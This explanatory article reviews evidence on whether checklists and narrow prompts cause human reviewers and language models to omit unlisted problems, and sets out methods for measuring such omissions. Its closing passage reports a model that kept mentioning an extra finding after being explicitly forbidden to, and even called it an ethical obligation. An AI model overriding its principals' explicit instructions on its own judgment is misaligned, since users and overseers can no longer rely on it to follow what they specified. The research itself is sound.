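# Checklists and open-ended prompts: how explicit rules affect which problems a language model finds

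## Two ways to ask for problems, and what studies of human reviewers found

A language model is a computer program, trained on text, that writes replies to instructions. Many people use these models to review work. A programmer asks one to look for bugs in new code, a lawyer for risky clauses in a contract, and a hospital for findings that a radiology report left out. The instruction, or prompt, can list the kinds of problem to look for or leave that choice to the model. A list could help the model find problems it would otherwise miss, but it could also lead the model to leave out problems that aren't on the list.

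Psychologists and software engineers studied this question in people long before anyone could test it on a language model. The worry about lists comes from their experiments, which support it less consistently than the famous examples suggest.

### Listed and unlisted problems

Suppose a school sends parents a half-page notice about a museum trip, with four mistakes in it. The trip costs £6 for each of 30 pupils, but the notice lists the total as £200 instead of £180. The first line gives the day as Tuesday, and the last line gives it as Wednesday. Every pupil gets a peanut butter sandwich, although two pupils on the attached list have peanut allergies. The coach returns at five, an hour after the caretaker locks the school gates.

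A *checklist prompt* names the rules or kinds of problem to check for, such as "check the sums, and check that the dates agree". With that prompt, the wrong total and the clashing dates are listed problems. The sandwiches and the locked gates are unlisted problems because the prompt doesn't mention them, though they are arguably more serious. An *open prompt* asks the model to report whatever is wrong or important, with no list. A *narrow task* asks the model to examine one named target, such as the total cost on the notice or a single finding in a medical report.

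People use narrow tasks and checklists for different purposes. Someone who asks only whether the total is right may want only that answer, so a model that doesn't mention the sandwiches has arguably done as it was told. But someone who writes twenty review rules usually wants a sound document, and the rules are a means to that end. Evidence about one kind of prompt therefore may not hold for the other.

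A review can be measured by its recall, the share of the real problems that the reviewer reports, and its precision, the share of the reported problems that are real. Suppose a model reviews the notice twice. With the open prompt, it reports the wrong total and the sandwiches, and makes two baseless complaints. With the checklist prompt, it reports the wrong total and the clashing dates, and makes one baseless complaint about a correct sum.

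| Prompt | Listed problems found | Unlisted problems found | False findings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Checklist | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The checklist looks better on these scores because recall is equal and precision is higher, but the parents still have not been warned about the peanuts. A list can have three effects: it can raise recall of listed problems, lower recall of unlisted ones, and change the number of false findings. Overall recall combines the first two, which cancel exactly in this example. *Narrowing* means only the second effect, a fall in the reporting of unlisted problems that the instruction causes. Measuring it requires counting unlisted problems separately and comparing how often the reviewer reports the same problem with and without the restriction.

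### Missing a gorilla

The best-known evidence that people can miss things while focused on a task comes from a video of a ball game. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) filmed three players in white and three in black, each team passing a basketball among themselves for 75 seconds. Each observer silently counted one team's passes. In a harder version, observers counted bounce passes and aerial passes separately. About 45 seconds in, a woman either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla costume walked through the players and stayed in view for five seconds. The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether the observer had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Of the 192 observers in the analysis, 46% had missed her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness,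 the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else.

The share of observers who noticed ranged from 8% to 100% across the sixteen conditions, each with twelve observers. The harder count lowered the rate from 64% to 45%. People also noticed the gorilla more often when it resembled the players they were watching. It was black, and 58% of the people who counted the black team's passes noticed it, against 27% of those who watched the white team. Even when the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, half of the twelve new observers in that extra condition missed it. Noticing correlated only weakly with errors in the count (0.15 on average), so the people who noticed don't seem to be the ones who had given up on counting.

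Everyone in that experiment had a counting task, so no group was comparable to a model given an open prompt. An older experiment by the psychologist Ulric Neisser's group used a similar video and included people who just watched the screen. They always noticed the umbrella woman, while six of the 28 observers who followed one team reported her. This comparison matters most for prompts because it shows the same video with and without a task, but it is less well documented. Simons and Chabris had to describe it from a 1979 overview, and Neisser's group never published full reports of many of these studies.

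Even experienced people can miss things they aren't looking for. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules (small lumps that may be cancerous), a task they knew well. The five scans had about ten nodules each, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where the team worked. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists did not see it, though eye tracking showed that many of them had looked straight at it.

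Missed diagnoses are more telling than a missed gorilla, and *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) collects several. In one case, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists asked to look for and rule out a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metallic object. The question seems to have narrowed their search, but proving that it caused the misses would require knowing how ophthalmologists do on the same case when the question is open. Another study in the review shows the benefit of naming a target. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that form of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average.

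Hults and colleagues are cautious about how much of this to call inattentional blindness. They require that the missed object be entirely unexpected, that people can complete the main task without detecting it, and that the experimenter measure noticing directly. Most of the medical studies in their 14 articles don't clearly meet these conditions. In one of their examples, a radiologist is told to look for a fracture *and* report anything else abnormal. Finding other abnormalities is then part of the job, so a miss has some other cause, such as attention split between two goals. A checklist that ends with "and anything else you notice" puts the reviewer in the radiologist's position, which is quite different from that of participants in the gorilla experiment.

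Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, describes newer work that found signs of awareness in people who did not knowingly see the object. All these experiments record whether observers failed to report the object, which doesn't establish how much their visual system registered.

### Finding one problem and missing the next

Radiologists call a related error *satisfaction of search*. After finding one abnormality in an image, readers tend to miss others, even ones they often detect when no other abnormality is present. The name reflects a theory that readers stop looking because finding something makes them feel the job is done.

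Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested the theory with a task that non-experts can do. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest. Each experimental scene had three versions, one with an easy face, one with a hard face, and one with both. The hard face was identical in the two versions that included it, and each participant saw only one version of each scene. The 60 participants knew that a scene could contain zero, one or two faces and that they should find them all, and they had about 30 seconds per scene. They found the hard face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% of the time when an easy face was also present. The drop was larger among 18 radiologists recruited at a congress in Vienna, from 69% to 50%, though the researchers had calculated that a reliable test needed about 40 people.

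Part of such a drop can be an artefact. An analyst who wants to know what happens *after* the easy face turns up will look only at scenes where the participant found the easy face first, or found nothing else. This throws out the scenes where the hard face came first, which are the ones where it was least hard. The detection rate then falls even if the first find does no damage at all. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this with a formula from earlier work. If *p* is the detection rate for the hard face alone, and *q* is the share of double finds in which the easy face came first, the rate to expect with no real effect is

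*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.58 and *q* near 0.88, that comes to about 55%. Participants found the hard face in only 46% of these cases, so a real loss remained.

Participants also stopped sooner after finding the easy face. They gave up after 12.8 seconds when they had found it but missed the hard one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a lone hard face. Those who tended to keep searching longer after a first find had a smaller loss (correlation −0.32).

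Early stopping probably doesn't fully explain these misses. In an earlier experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities when another was added, even though they spent just as long on the images. Some researchers think that finding one abnormality makes the reader look for more of the same kind; others think that it uses up mental capacity needed for the rest of the search. Results with CT scans, which show the body in slices, gave early stopping more support, since readers spent 12 seconds less on the slices away from the added nodule.

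These participants had no checklist and worked under something close to an open instruction, yet they still left things out, so a person's open review can't be assumed to be complete. A checklist might make omissions more common by giving the reader an easy early success, or less common by making the reader go on to the next item. Hollingworth and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Software inspection with and without a checklist

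The studies of human reviewers most similar to checklist prompting come from software engineering. Before writing a program, developers often write a requirements specification, which describes what the system must do. Reviewers then inspect the specification for faults. In the 1990s, several groups compared different instructions for how to do this.

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports the first of these experiments, with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two specifications, one for a water-level monitoring system and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, all made in writing the specifications rather than planted. Each reviewer had two hours per document and used one of three methods. Unguided reviewers searched for all kinds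 of faults in their own way. Checklist reviewers had a list of detailed questions taken from several industrial checklists. Scenario reviewers each had a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types, and members of a team could take different classes.

Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*). Teams found, on average, the following shares of the known faults.

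| Reviewers and document | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best throughout. The checklist never beat unguided reading, and among the professionals it did significantly worse, although each figure for professionals averages only two teams. The data do not show whether the checklist narrowed the professionals' attention to the faults it covered, because Porter and Votta give rates for whole documents and do not separate those faults from the ones it left out. The checklist covered most of the faults, so there were few others to miss. It may have done worse because answering general questions was a poor use of the two hours.

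Scenarios are the better test of whether guidance narrows people's search, because they covered only about half of the faults on the checklist and each reviewer worked through just one scenario. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000), which summarises nine experiments of this family, reports that scenario reviewers did not miss more of the faults outside their scenarios. In the 1995 study, they found significantly more of the faults that their scenarios targeted, and all three methods had similar detection rates for the other faults.

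This is the most direct human evidence on unlisted problems, and it goes against narrowing. I would not lean on it too hard.

The experiment has two weaknesses, though. It found no significant difference, but with only a few dozen students it could have missed a modest loss. Every reviewer, including the scenario readers, also had a general fault classification with eight categories, from missing functions to ambiguous wording, so the experiment didn't test a narrow instruction on its own.

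The advantage of scenarios did not replicate reliably either. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original team's materials with 30 students at the University of Bari and found no benefit from scenarios, even for the faults they targeted. Students again detected the other faults at similar rates under all three methods. At Strathclyde, 50 students did better with scenarios than with a checklist on the cruise control document but not on the water level one. At Linköping, 24 students showed no difference. A meta-analysis of five of the experiments found that the effects varied too much to treat as one effect. It suggested that the American participants may have known the notation better and been more used to cars with cruise control, but the available data could not test this. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance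 for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) compared reading scenarios with focused checklists among 43 graduate students. It found no difference in effectiveness or efficiency, and the students preferred the checklists.

A related technique gives each reviewer a point of view, such as that of a future user, designer or tester of the system, instead of a class of fault. The different perspectives should lead reviewers to different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, ten per perspective, and found no significant difference in which faults the groups detected. Their simulations indicated that a group of this size was enough to reveal fairly small differences. Perspective readers did beat unguided readers in several of the other experiments, so the guidance had some effect on how much people found, but no noticeable effect on which kinds of fault they found.

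More instruction did not always help reviewers. In an experiment with 48 students in Trondheim, reviewers who used a version of perspective reading with extra directions took longer and suggested fewer possible faults, and their detection rate was no higher.

Expectation is one likely reason that people miss the gorilla but find faults outside their scenario about as often as other inspectors do. An inspector knows that the document contains many kinds of faults and that the job is to find them, whereas nobody counting passes expects a gorilla. The faults outside a scenario also appear in the same sentences as the faults inside it, and the inspector has two hours to reread them. No experiment here varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the danger of a list depends less on its length than on whether the reviewer still understands the job as finding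 whatever is wrong.

### From people to models

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, makes the analogy explicit and reports that several models mentioned dangerous findings far less often under narrow instructions than under open ones. One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that the people in the gorilla experiment were too, and that they missed the gorilla because they had been told to count passes.

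The reply is partly right, but almost nobody who missed the gorilla could report it when the experimenters asked. Of the observers who answered no to the first question, only one changed their answer in response to the next three. The video was over, so they could not go back to what they had missed. A model that has just answered a question about the total cost still has the entire notice in its input, and a second question can direct it to the sandwiches. So the human result mostly reflects what people notice, while a model's omission could equally reflect how it interpreted what the user wanted. Shin also expects the mechanisms to differ, because the networks behind these models do not share the human limit on attention.

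For the same reason, the human miss rates (46% of observers, 83% of radiologists) cannot be used to predict how often a given model will miss something. Early stopping also has no straightforward counterpart in models, because a model reads all of a short document before it starts writing, though it may still end its answer early. The human studies provide little evidence about false findings, because the inspection experiments mostly counted true faults and participants in the forest task seldom clicked where there was no face.

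Models are much easier to study than people in one respect, because a model that keeps no memory between runs can review the school notice a hundred times each under the open prompt and the checklist. Someone who has spotted the gorilla will look for it in later trials, so researchers get only one clean trial from each person and have to compare different groups.

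## How to measure whether a list narrows the search

A model can review the same school notice many times without remembering it, so an experimenter can use a *within-item* design, in which the model reviews each document under both an open prompt and a restricted one, in separate conversations. The experimenter scores only the unlisted problems, which in the notice are the sandwiches and the locked gates. Some problems are much easier to spot than others, but that doesn't distort the comparison because each problem appears under both prompts.

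The experimenter has to know the unlisted problems in advance. Shin built 64 radiology scenarios by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings that the narrow instruction didn't mention. With a checklist, the experimenter also has to decide which problems the list covers. "Check that the dates agree" covers the clash between Tuesday and Wednesday, but people could disagree about whether it covers a coach that returns after the gates are locked. An experimenter who decides this after reading the answers can make the effect larger or smaller.

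### The reporting gap

Shin scores each item, here a document with one unlisted problem, as 1 if the model reports the problem and 0 if it doesn't. The gap for that item is

*R*(open) − *R*(restricted).

Shin then averages the gap over only the items the model reported under the open prompt, where *R*(open) = 1. This excludes problems the model can't find anyway. If the model misses the peanut allergies even when asked what is wrong with the notice, there is no reason to attribute the same omission to the checklist.

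Suppose a model reviews 100 documents, each with one problem that is not on the checklist. It reports 80 of these problems under the open prompt and 50 under the checklist, including 44 that it reports under both.

| | Checklist run reports it | Checklist run misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open run reports it | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Open run misses it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

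The raw gap is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. Shin's conditional gap uses only the top row, where the checklist run missed 36 of 80 problems, or 45%. It excludes the six problems that only the checklist run found, so it can never be negative, even if a list makes a model report more unlisted problems overall.

### Comparing losses with gains

McNemar's test (1947) uses both kinds of disagreement. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to check whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. The 44 documents where both runs succeeded and the 14 where both failed don't help show which prompt is better. The other 42 are 36 losses and 6 gains. If the checklist made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about three times in a million. The 95%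 confidence interval for the raw gap runs from about 19 to 41 percentage points.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they want to know only whether a model got worse. A checklist could also help a model notice unlisted problems, so a two-sided test is safer here. The exact coin-toss calculation works for any number of disagreements. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses it for fewer than 25 disagreements and the older chi-squared approximation above that.

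The test treats the documents as independent, but often they are not. Shin's 64 scenarios reuse eight nodules and eight findings. When Shin treated the scenarios as independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's report rate under the narrow instruction was 2% to 14%. Allowing for the shared templates widened it to 0% to 23%. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found a more extreme case in a public set of programs, where 533 pairs of correct and buggy code came from 91 distinct tasks.

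### A 20% gap with no effect

Suppose the experimenter runs the same open prompt twice. Each run finds 80 of the 100 problems, and chance alone determines which. The second run should find 64 (80%) of the 80 problems that the first run found and miss the other 16. The conditional gap is therefore 16/80 = 20%, even though the prompts were identical. The raw gap is zero, and McNemar's test compares 16 losses with 16 gains.

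The error comes from selecting problems by the result of a single run. Some of the 80 problems found in the first run were found by luck, which doesn't carry over to the second. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes the same pattern in comparisons between models, where questions with high initial accuracy mostly got worse and those with low initial accuracy mostly improved.

The size of the false gap depends on how chance is spread across the problems. If problem *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of being reported in any one open run, the expected false gap is

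1 − mean(*p*ᵢ²) / mean(*p*ᵢ).

This gives 20% when the model finds each problem with a probability of 0.8, and zero when the model always finds the same 80 problems and never finds the other 20. The model finds 80% of the problems on average in both cases, so the experimenter has to measure the false gap by repeating the open prompt.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured the reverse of this error. Researchers who want to know whether training has given a model new abilities often select the problems it never solved beforehand. Xu and colleagues selected 25 competition mathematics problems that the model Qwen3-8B had failed in all 128 attempts. They then gave the same model, without further training, another 128 attempts at each problem, and it solved seven at least once. The usual measure would count these as new abilities on 28% of the problems, even though the model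 had not changed.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, doesn't remove the variation. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons at that setting, the unchanged model lost 9 of 200 problems and gained 6. Much of the variation came from how servers group simultaneous requests, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When the researchers sent requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 in 200 to 4.

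Reviews for security flaws vary more. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, in which OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini judged the same 8,115 places in the code. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, but two runs overlapped by only 79%, and just 56 of the 243 distinct findings appeared in all ten. Labelling one run "open" and another "checklist" would therefore give a conditional gap of about 21%.

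The variation also depends on the kind of finding. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) repeated identical scans five times with several configurations of Claude, Anthropic's model. Of the 158 findings that the company Snyk's own rule-based scanner had also flagged, 134 appeared in every run. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run. Snyk sells the scanner, and the second group mixes false alarms with what are probably real bugs the scanner missed. Even so, an experimenter shouldn't assume that unlisted problems are as repeatable as listed ones, so the baseline has to come from the same unlisted problems that the checklist is tested on.

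### Open runs as a baseline

To get that baseline, the experimenter takes the problems one open run finds, then counts how many a second open run misses and how many the checklist run misses. If the second open run misses 20% and the checklist run misses 45%, the checklist accounts for the remaining 25 percentage points. This difference averages the ordinary reporting gap across problems, giving more weight to those the open prompt finds often.

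A ratio also works as a measure. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tested whether AI agents take the same steps when a task is in a different language. They ran every condition twice and divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in one language. In the example here, the checklist run keeps 55% of the selected problems and a second open run keeps 80%, so the checklist run keeps 55/80, or about 69%, as many as the second open run.

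A baseline needs more than one repeat. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent false expansions by requiring two successes instead of one. The false rate fell to zero in a single comparison, but it was 5.8% across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

The flaw probably doesn't explain Shin's results. In the text scenarios, the open prompt brought out nearly every dangerous finding, so few of them could have been lucky. In the image experiment, the rates under the open prompt were lower, as low as 67% for one kind of object. But among the genuine chest X-rays, no model ever mentioned the inserted object *only* under the narrow task, and chance alone would have produced some such cases.

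An open prompt and a checklist also differ in wording, which can affect results more than rerunning the same prompt does. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing the request moved scores more than rerunning it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model judge, a language model that scores other models' output. The judge's scores agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 to 0.95 on a rerun, but only about 0.7 after an equivalent rewording (0 is agreement no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). So a second baseline should compare open prompts that are worded differently. The checklist also needs several wordings, a precaution that *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) recommends for prompt comparisons in code review.

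### False alarms and d′

A model that flags every sentence will flag the one about the sandwiches, so an open prompt might look better only because it makes the model readier to flag things. To check this, the experimenter needs cases without problems, such as a copy of the notice for a class without allergies at a school that locks its gates at six.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates how well a reviewer can tell real problems from harmless details from how much evidence it needs before it reports one. With *H* as the share of real problems reported and *F* as the share of problem-free cases flagged, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

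*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to report.

| Prompt | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Checklist, fewer false alarms | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 |
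| Checklist, same false alarms | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Both checklist rows show the same narrowing, a loss of 30 points. In the first, the model tells problems from harmless details about as well as before but flags fewer of both, so the user gets fewer false alarms. In the second, the model misses just as many problems, but false alarms don't fall. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model rates damage to buildings, makes the reverse point that flagging more can raise recall even when the model's ability to tell problems from harmless details stays the same or gets worse.

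Shin ran a control of this kind with 11 images that had no inserted object. GPT-4o reported something artificial in four of them under the open instruction, but no model did so when given the narrow task of counting ribs. The open instruction gave *d′* values between 1.38 and 2.32, so the reports it produced reflected real detection. The control can't show whether the two OpenAI models could still detect objects during the counting task. They never mentioned an object, whether or not one was present, and *d′* can't distinguish a model that fails to detect an object from one that detects it but doesn't report it. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version without that assumption, which can use the model's confidence ratings.

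### Answer length and compute

A short answer has less room for unlisted problems. In one of Shin's experiments, answers averaged 189 characters under a single narrow question and 1,770 under the open instruction. An experimenter can give both prompts the same length limit, or ask for the same number of findings. But if a checklist narrows the search partly by making answers shorter, equal lengths remove part of the effect that users would experience. It is better to report the gap at both natural and equal lengths.

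Computing budgets need the same care. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a difference between languages of 0.063 when output limits were unequal and 0.088 when they were equal, so the unequal limits had hidden part of the effect. A tight limit can also prevent a model from answering. In Shin's study, GPT-5 sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning before it wrote anything, leaving only 9 of 24 pairs usable for one comparison.

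### Deciding what counts as reported

The measurement depends on deciding whether each answer mentions the problem. Shin used two model judges for this, and their agreement on the text scenarios was high (kappa = 0.895). High agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since both judges can make the same mistake. They also read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could miss findings that came later. The only human check was Shin's own spot-checking.

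Judges also add noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges changed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts on repeat trials at temperature zero. Comparing open runs with each other includes this noise in the baseline, provided the same judges score every run. It doesn't correct for a judge that consistently misreads one style of answer, such as a yes-or-no checklist. To catch this, people who don't know which prompt produced each answer should score a random sample from each condition. Farrag used another check that is easy to copy, giving the model judges explanations with known faults, including some that blamed the wrong line of the right program. The judges correctly classified all 60 of these harder test cases, half of them genuine and half altered.

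The answer key needs checking too. Farrag compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict on a program with one that also asked for an explanation and a fix. The longer prompt raised the rejection rate for supposedly correct programs by 5.4 points. Further testing then found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit, and correcting the labels reduced the increase to 2.2 points. In a checklist experiment, a real problem missing from both the checklist and the answer key would count as a false alarm when the model reported it, which would unfairly lower the open prompt's score.

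### "Check these" and "check only these"

Shin used two restricted instructions. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the other told the model to report only the nodule. A model that leaves out a collapsed lung under the second instruction is following an explicit order, so the omission shows how far the model will follow an instruction but is weak evidence of what an ordinary checklist does.

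The instruction "Check the sums and the dates" neither tells the model to ignore other problems nor invites it to report them. Most people who write review rules probably mean something like this, so experiments should test this wording. An experiment that adds the word "only" should report that result separately.

### A four-arm test

An experiment that could settle the practical question would compare four ways of reviewing the same documents.

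| Arm | Instruction for the school notice |
|---|---|
| Open | Report whatever is wrong. |
| Checklist | Check the sums, and check that the dates agree. |
| Checklist plus | Check the sums, check that the dates agree, and report anything else that is wrong. |
| Propose-then-verify | First report whatever is wrong. Then, in a second step, check each finding against the notice and consult the rules for anything missed. |

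Each document would contain some problems that are on the checklist and some that are not, and would have a matching version with no problems. The test would run each prompt condition several times, in several wordings, and the runs with open-ended prompts would also serve as the baseline.

Noisier results require more documents. If two identical runs each independently have an 80% chance of finding the problem in a document, they will disagree on about 32 documents in 100. With that much noise, Kübler and colleagues' formula gives about 200 documents for an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point loss with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and about 800 for a 5-point loss. Averaging over repeated runs reduces these numbers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that for a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest detectable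 difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs can't make up for a narrow or unrepresentative choice of documents, though.

The experimenter should also decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. Farrag set that threshold at five points and planned a test of whether the difference was reliably smaller than that. Without such a test, a study too small to detect narrowing can look like evidence that there is none.

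Comparing the open and checklist arms shows how many unlisted problems the list makes the model miss and how many more listed ones, if any, it helps the model find. If the extra clause in "checklist plus" recovers the missed problems, that clause is enough to fix the prompt. If it doesn't, the list itself may be drawing the model away from them, or the clause may be too weak.

Propose-then-verify has an unfair advantage because it gives the model two attempts. In the Pillow scans, running the same scan a second time added 32 findings on average. The other arms therefore need a second pass that uses as much compute, with the results of both passes merged. The experimenter should also score the findings before and after verification, because a model that found the locked gates in its first pass may discard them in the second if no rule mentions gates.

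## Experiments that give a model one narrow task

The most direct evidence of narrowing in language models comes from experiments that Shin ran in June 2026 on seven models from three companies. Each experiment compares an open prompt with a request about a single target, so they test narrow tasks rather than checklists. Shin calls the resulting difference the inattentional gap, after the inattentional blindness of people who miss the gorilla.

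### A nodule and a collapsed lung

In the largest experiment, four models read 64 written descriptions of chest imaging. Every description included a lung nodule and one dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that collapses a lung and presses on the heart) or free air under the diaphragm, which often means a hole in the stomach or bowel. Each model read every description under three different instructions. The open prompt asked for all clinically significant findings, the work-up request asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the exclusive instruction asked for the nodule and nothing else.

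Under the open prompt, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. Under the work-up request, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Under the exclusive instruction, none of the four models ever reported it.

GPT-4o dropped the finding in 59 of the 64 scenarios, and it never reported the finding only under the work-up request. The exact percentages are less certain, because the model judges read only the beginning of each answer. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the work-up request and had the judges read the full answers. This time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported the finding in 19% to 20% of cases. Either the judges had missed findings that came late in the original answers, or OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime, or both. For these two models, a gap of about 80 percentage points is a safer estimate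 than 92.

In the repeat, the judges also checked whether the models had completed the nodule work-up they were asked for. They counted a work-up as complete if it included specific details of the nodule, such as its size, margins or density. Across the four models, 91% of answers passed. GPT-4o completed the work-up in 88% of cases and left out the dangerous finding in 80%; GPT-4o mini did so in 91% and 81%. In 69% to 75% of cases, the same answer completed the work-up and left out the finding, which is about the rate expected if the two were unrelated. A hospital that checked only the quality of the nodule work-ups therefore could not tell which ones had left out a collapsed lung.

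These rates come from a single wording of the request. In a separate experiment on answer length, Haiku reported the finding in 0% to 88% of cases, depending on whether the request contained one, two or three questions about the nodule. Haiku's 53% rate could therefore be very different with another hospital's prompt.

Shin built a second set of 36 driving scenarios, each with a car in front (the lead vehicle) and a hazard, such as a child entering the road.

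| Instruction | Radiology: danger reported | Driving: hazard reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | about 100% | about 100% |
| Ordinary narrow request | 8% to 53% | 58% to 97% |
| Exclusive instruction | 0% | 8% to 33% |

The ranges run from the lowest of the four models to the highest. Shin thinks the loss was smaller in driving because a child in the road is harder to ignore than a line in a radiology description. That is plausible, but the two sets differ in other ways. The driving request asked only for the lead vehicle's "status", a smaller job than a detailed work-up. A child in the road also affects what the lead vehicle will do next, so mentioning the child is arguably part of the task, whereas a collapsed lung has little to do with the features of a nodule. The experiment didn't vary these differences separately.

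### Counting ribs

For the image experiment, Shin made 48 pictures from 12 chest images by pasting a small yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right lung. The narrow task was to count the pairs of ribs carefully. The open prompt asked the model to describe everything it saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

| Model | Star reported, counting ribs | Star reported, open prompt | False alarms, open prompt |
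|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 79% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% | 0% |

Results for the disc were similar. The last column covers the control images, which had no inserted object. GPT-4o's false alarms on those images suggest that some of its correct reports were lucky.

The open prompt is a bigger concern because it told the models to look for artificial things, which makes the star closer to a listed problem than an unlisted one. The gap in the table combines any loss from counting ribs with any gain from the hint. Separating the two would require a third condition in which the models were only asked to describe the image.

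The pictures also had flaws, which Shin found after the experiment. Two scenes appeared twice, and two others were a labelled anatomical drawing and a photograph of old X-ray equipment rather than X-rays. Removing them left eight scenes and barely changed the largest gaps. GPT-4o still reported the star 0% of the time while counting and 94% under the open prompt. Some smaller gaps became uncertain. For example, Sonnet reported the disc in 81% of the remaining images while counting and in all of them under the open prompt, a difference of three images.

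A yellow star on an X-ray is harmless. Shin also tried real X-rays with nothing added, and at least one model that reported an enlarged heart under the open prompt left it out when asked to count ribs. But Shin couldn't calculate a reliable rate, because the judges disagreed too much about real findings and the models refused too many of the images.

### Models from three companies

Shin then gave 24 of the radiology scenarios to three larger models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All three reported the dangerous finding every time under the open prompt. Gemini reported it in 0% to 9% of cases under the two restricted instructions, and GPT-5 never reported it under either.

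GPT-5's result for the work-up request is weak evidence because the model often ran out of output before answering, leaving only 9 of the 24 scenarios for comparison. It reported the other finding in none of the nine, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 34% even if the missing answers were a random sample. They may not have been, since GPT-5 could have reasoned longest when deciding whether to mention the other finding. At the extreme, if it would have reported the finding in all 15 missing scenarios, its true rate would be 63%. The result for the exclusive instruction is much firmer because only three scenarios are missing.

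Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases under the restricted instructions. One answer introduced it as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then tried a harsher instruction, which forbade mentioning any other finding or any safety or ethical caveat and counted doing so as a failure of the task. Opus still reported the finding in 96% of cases, and in 92% to 100% when Shin repeated the test.

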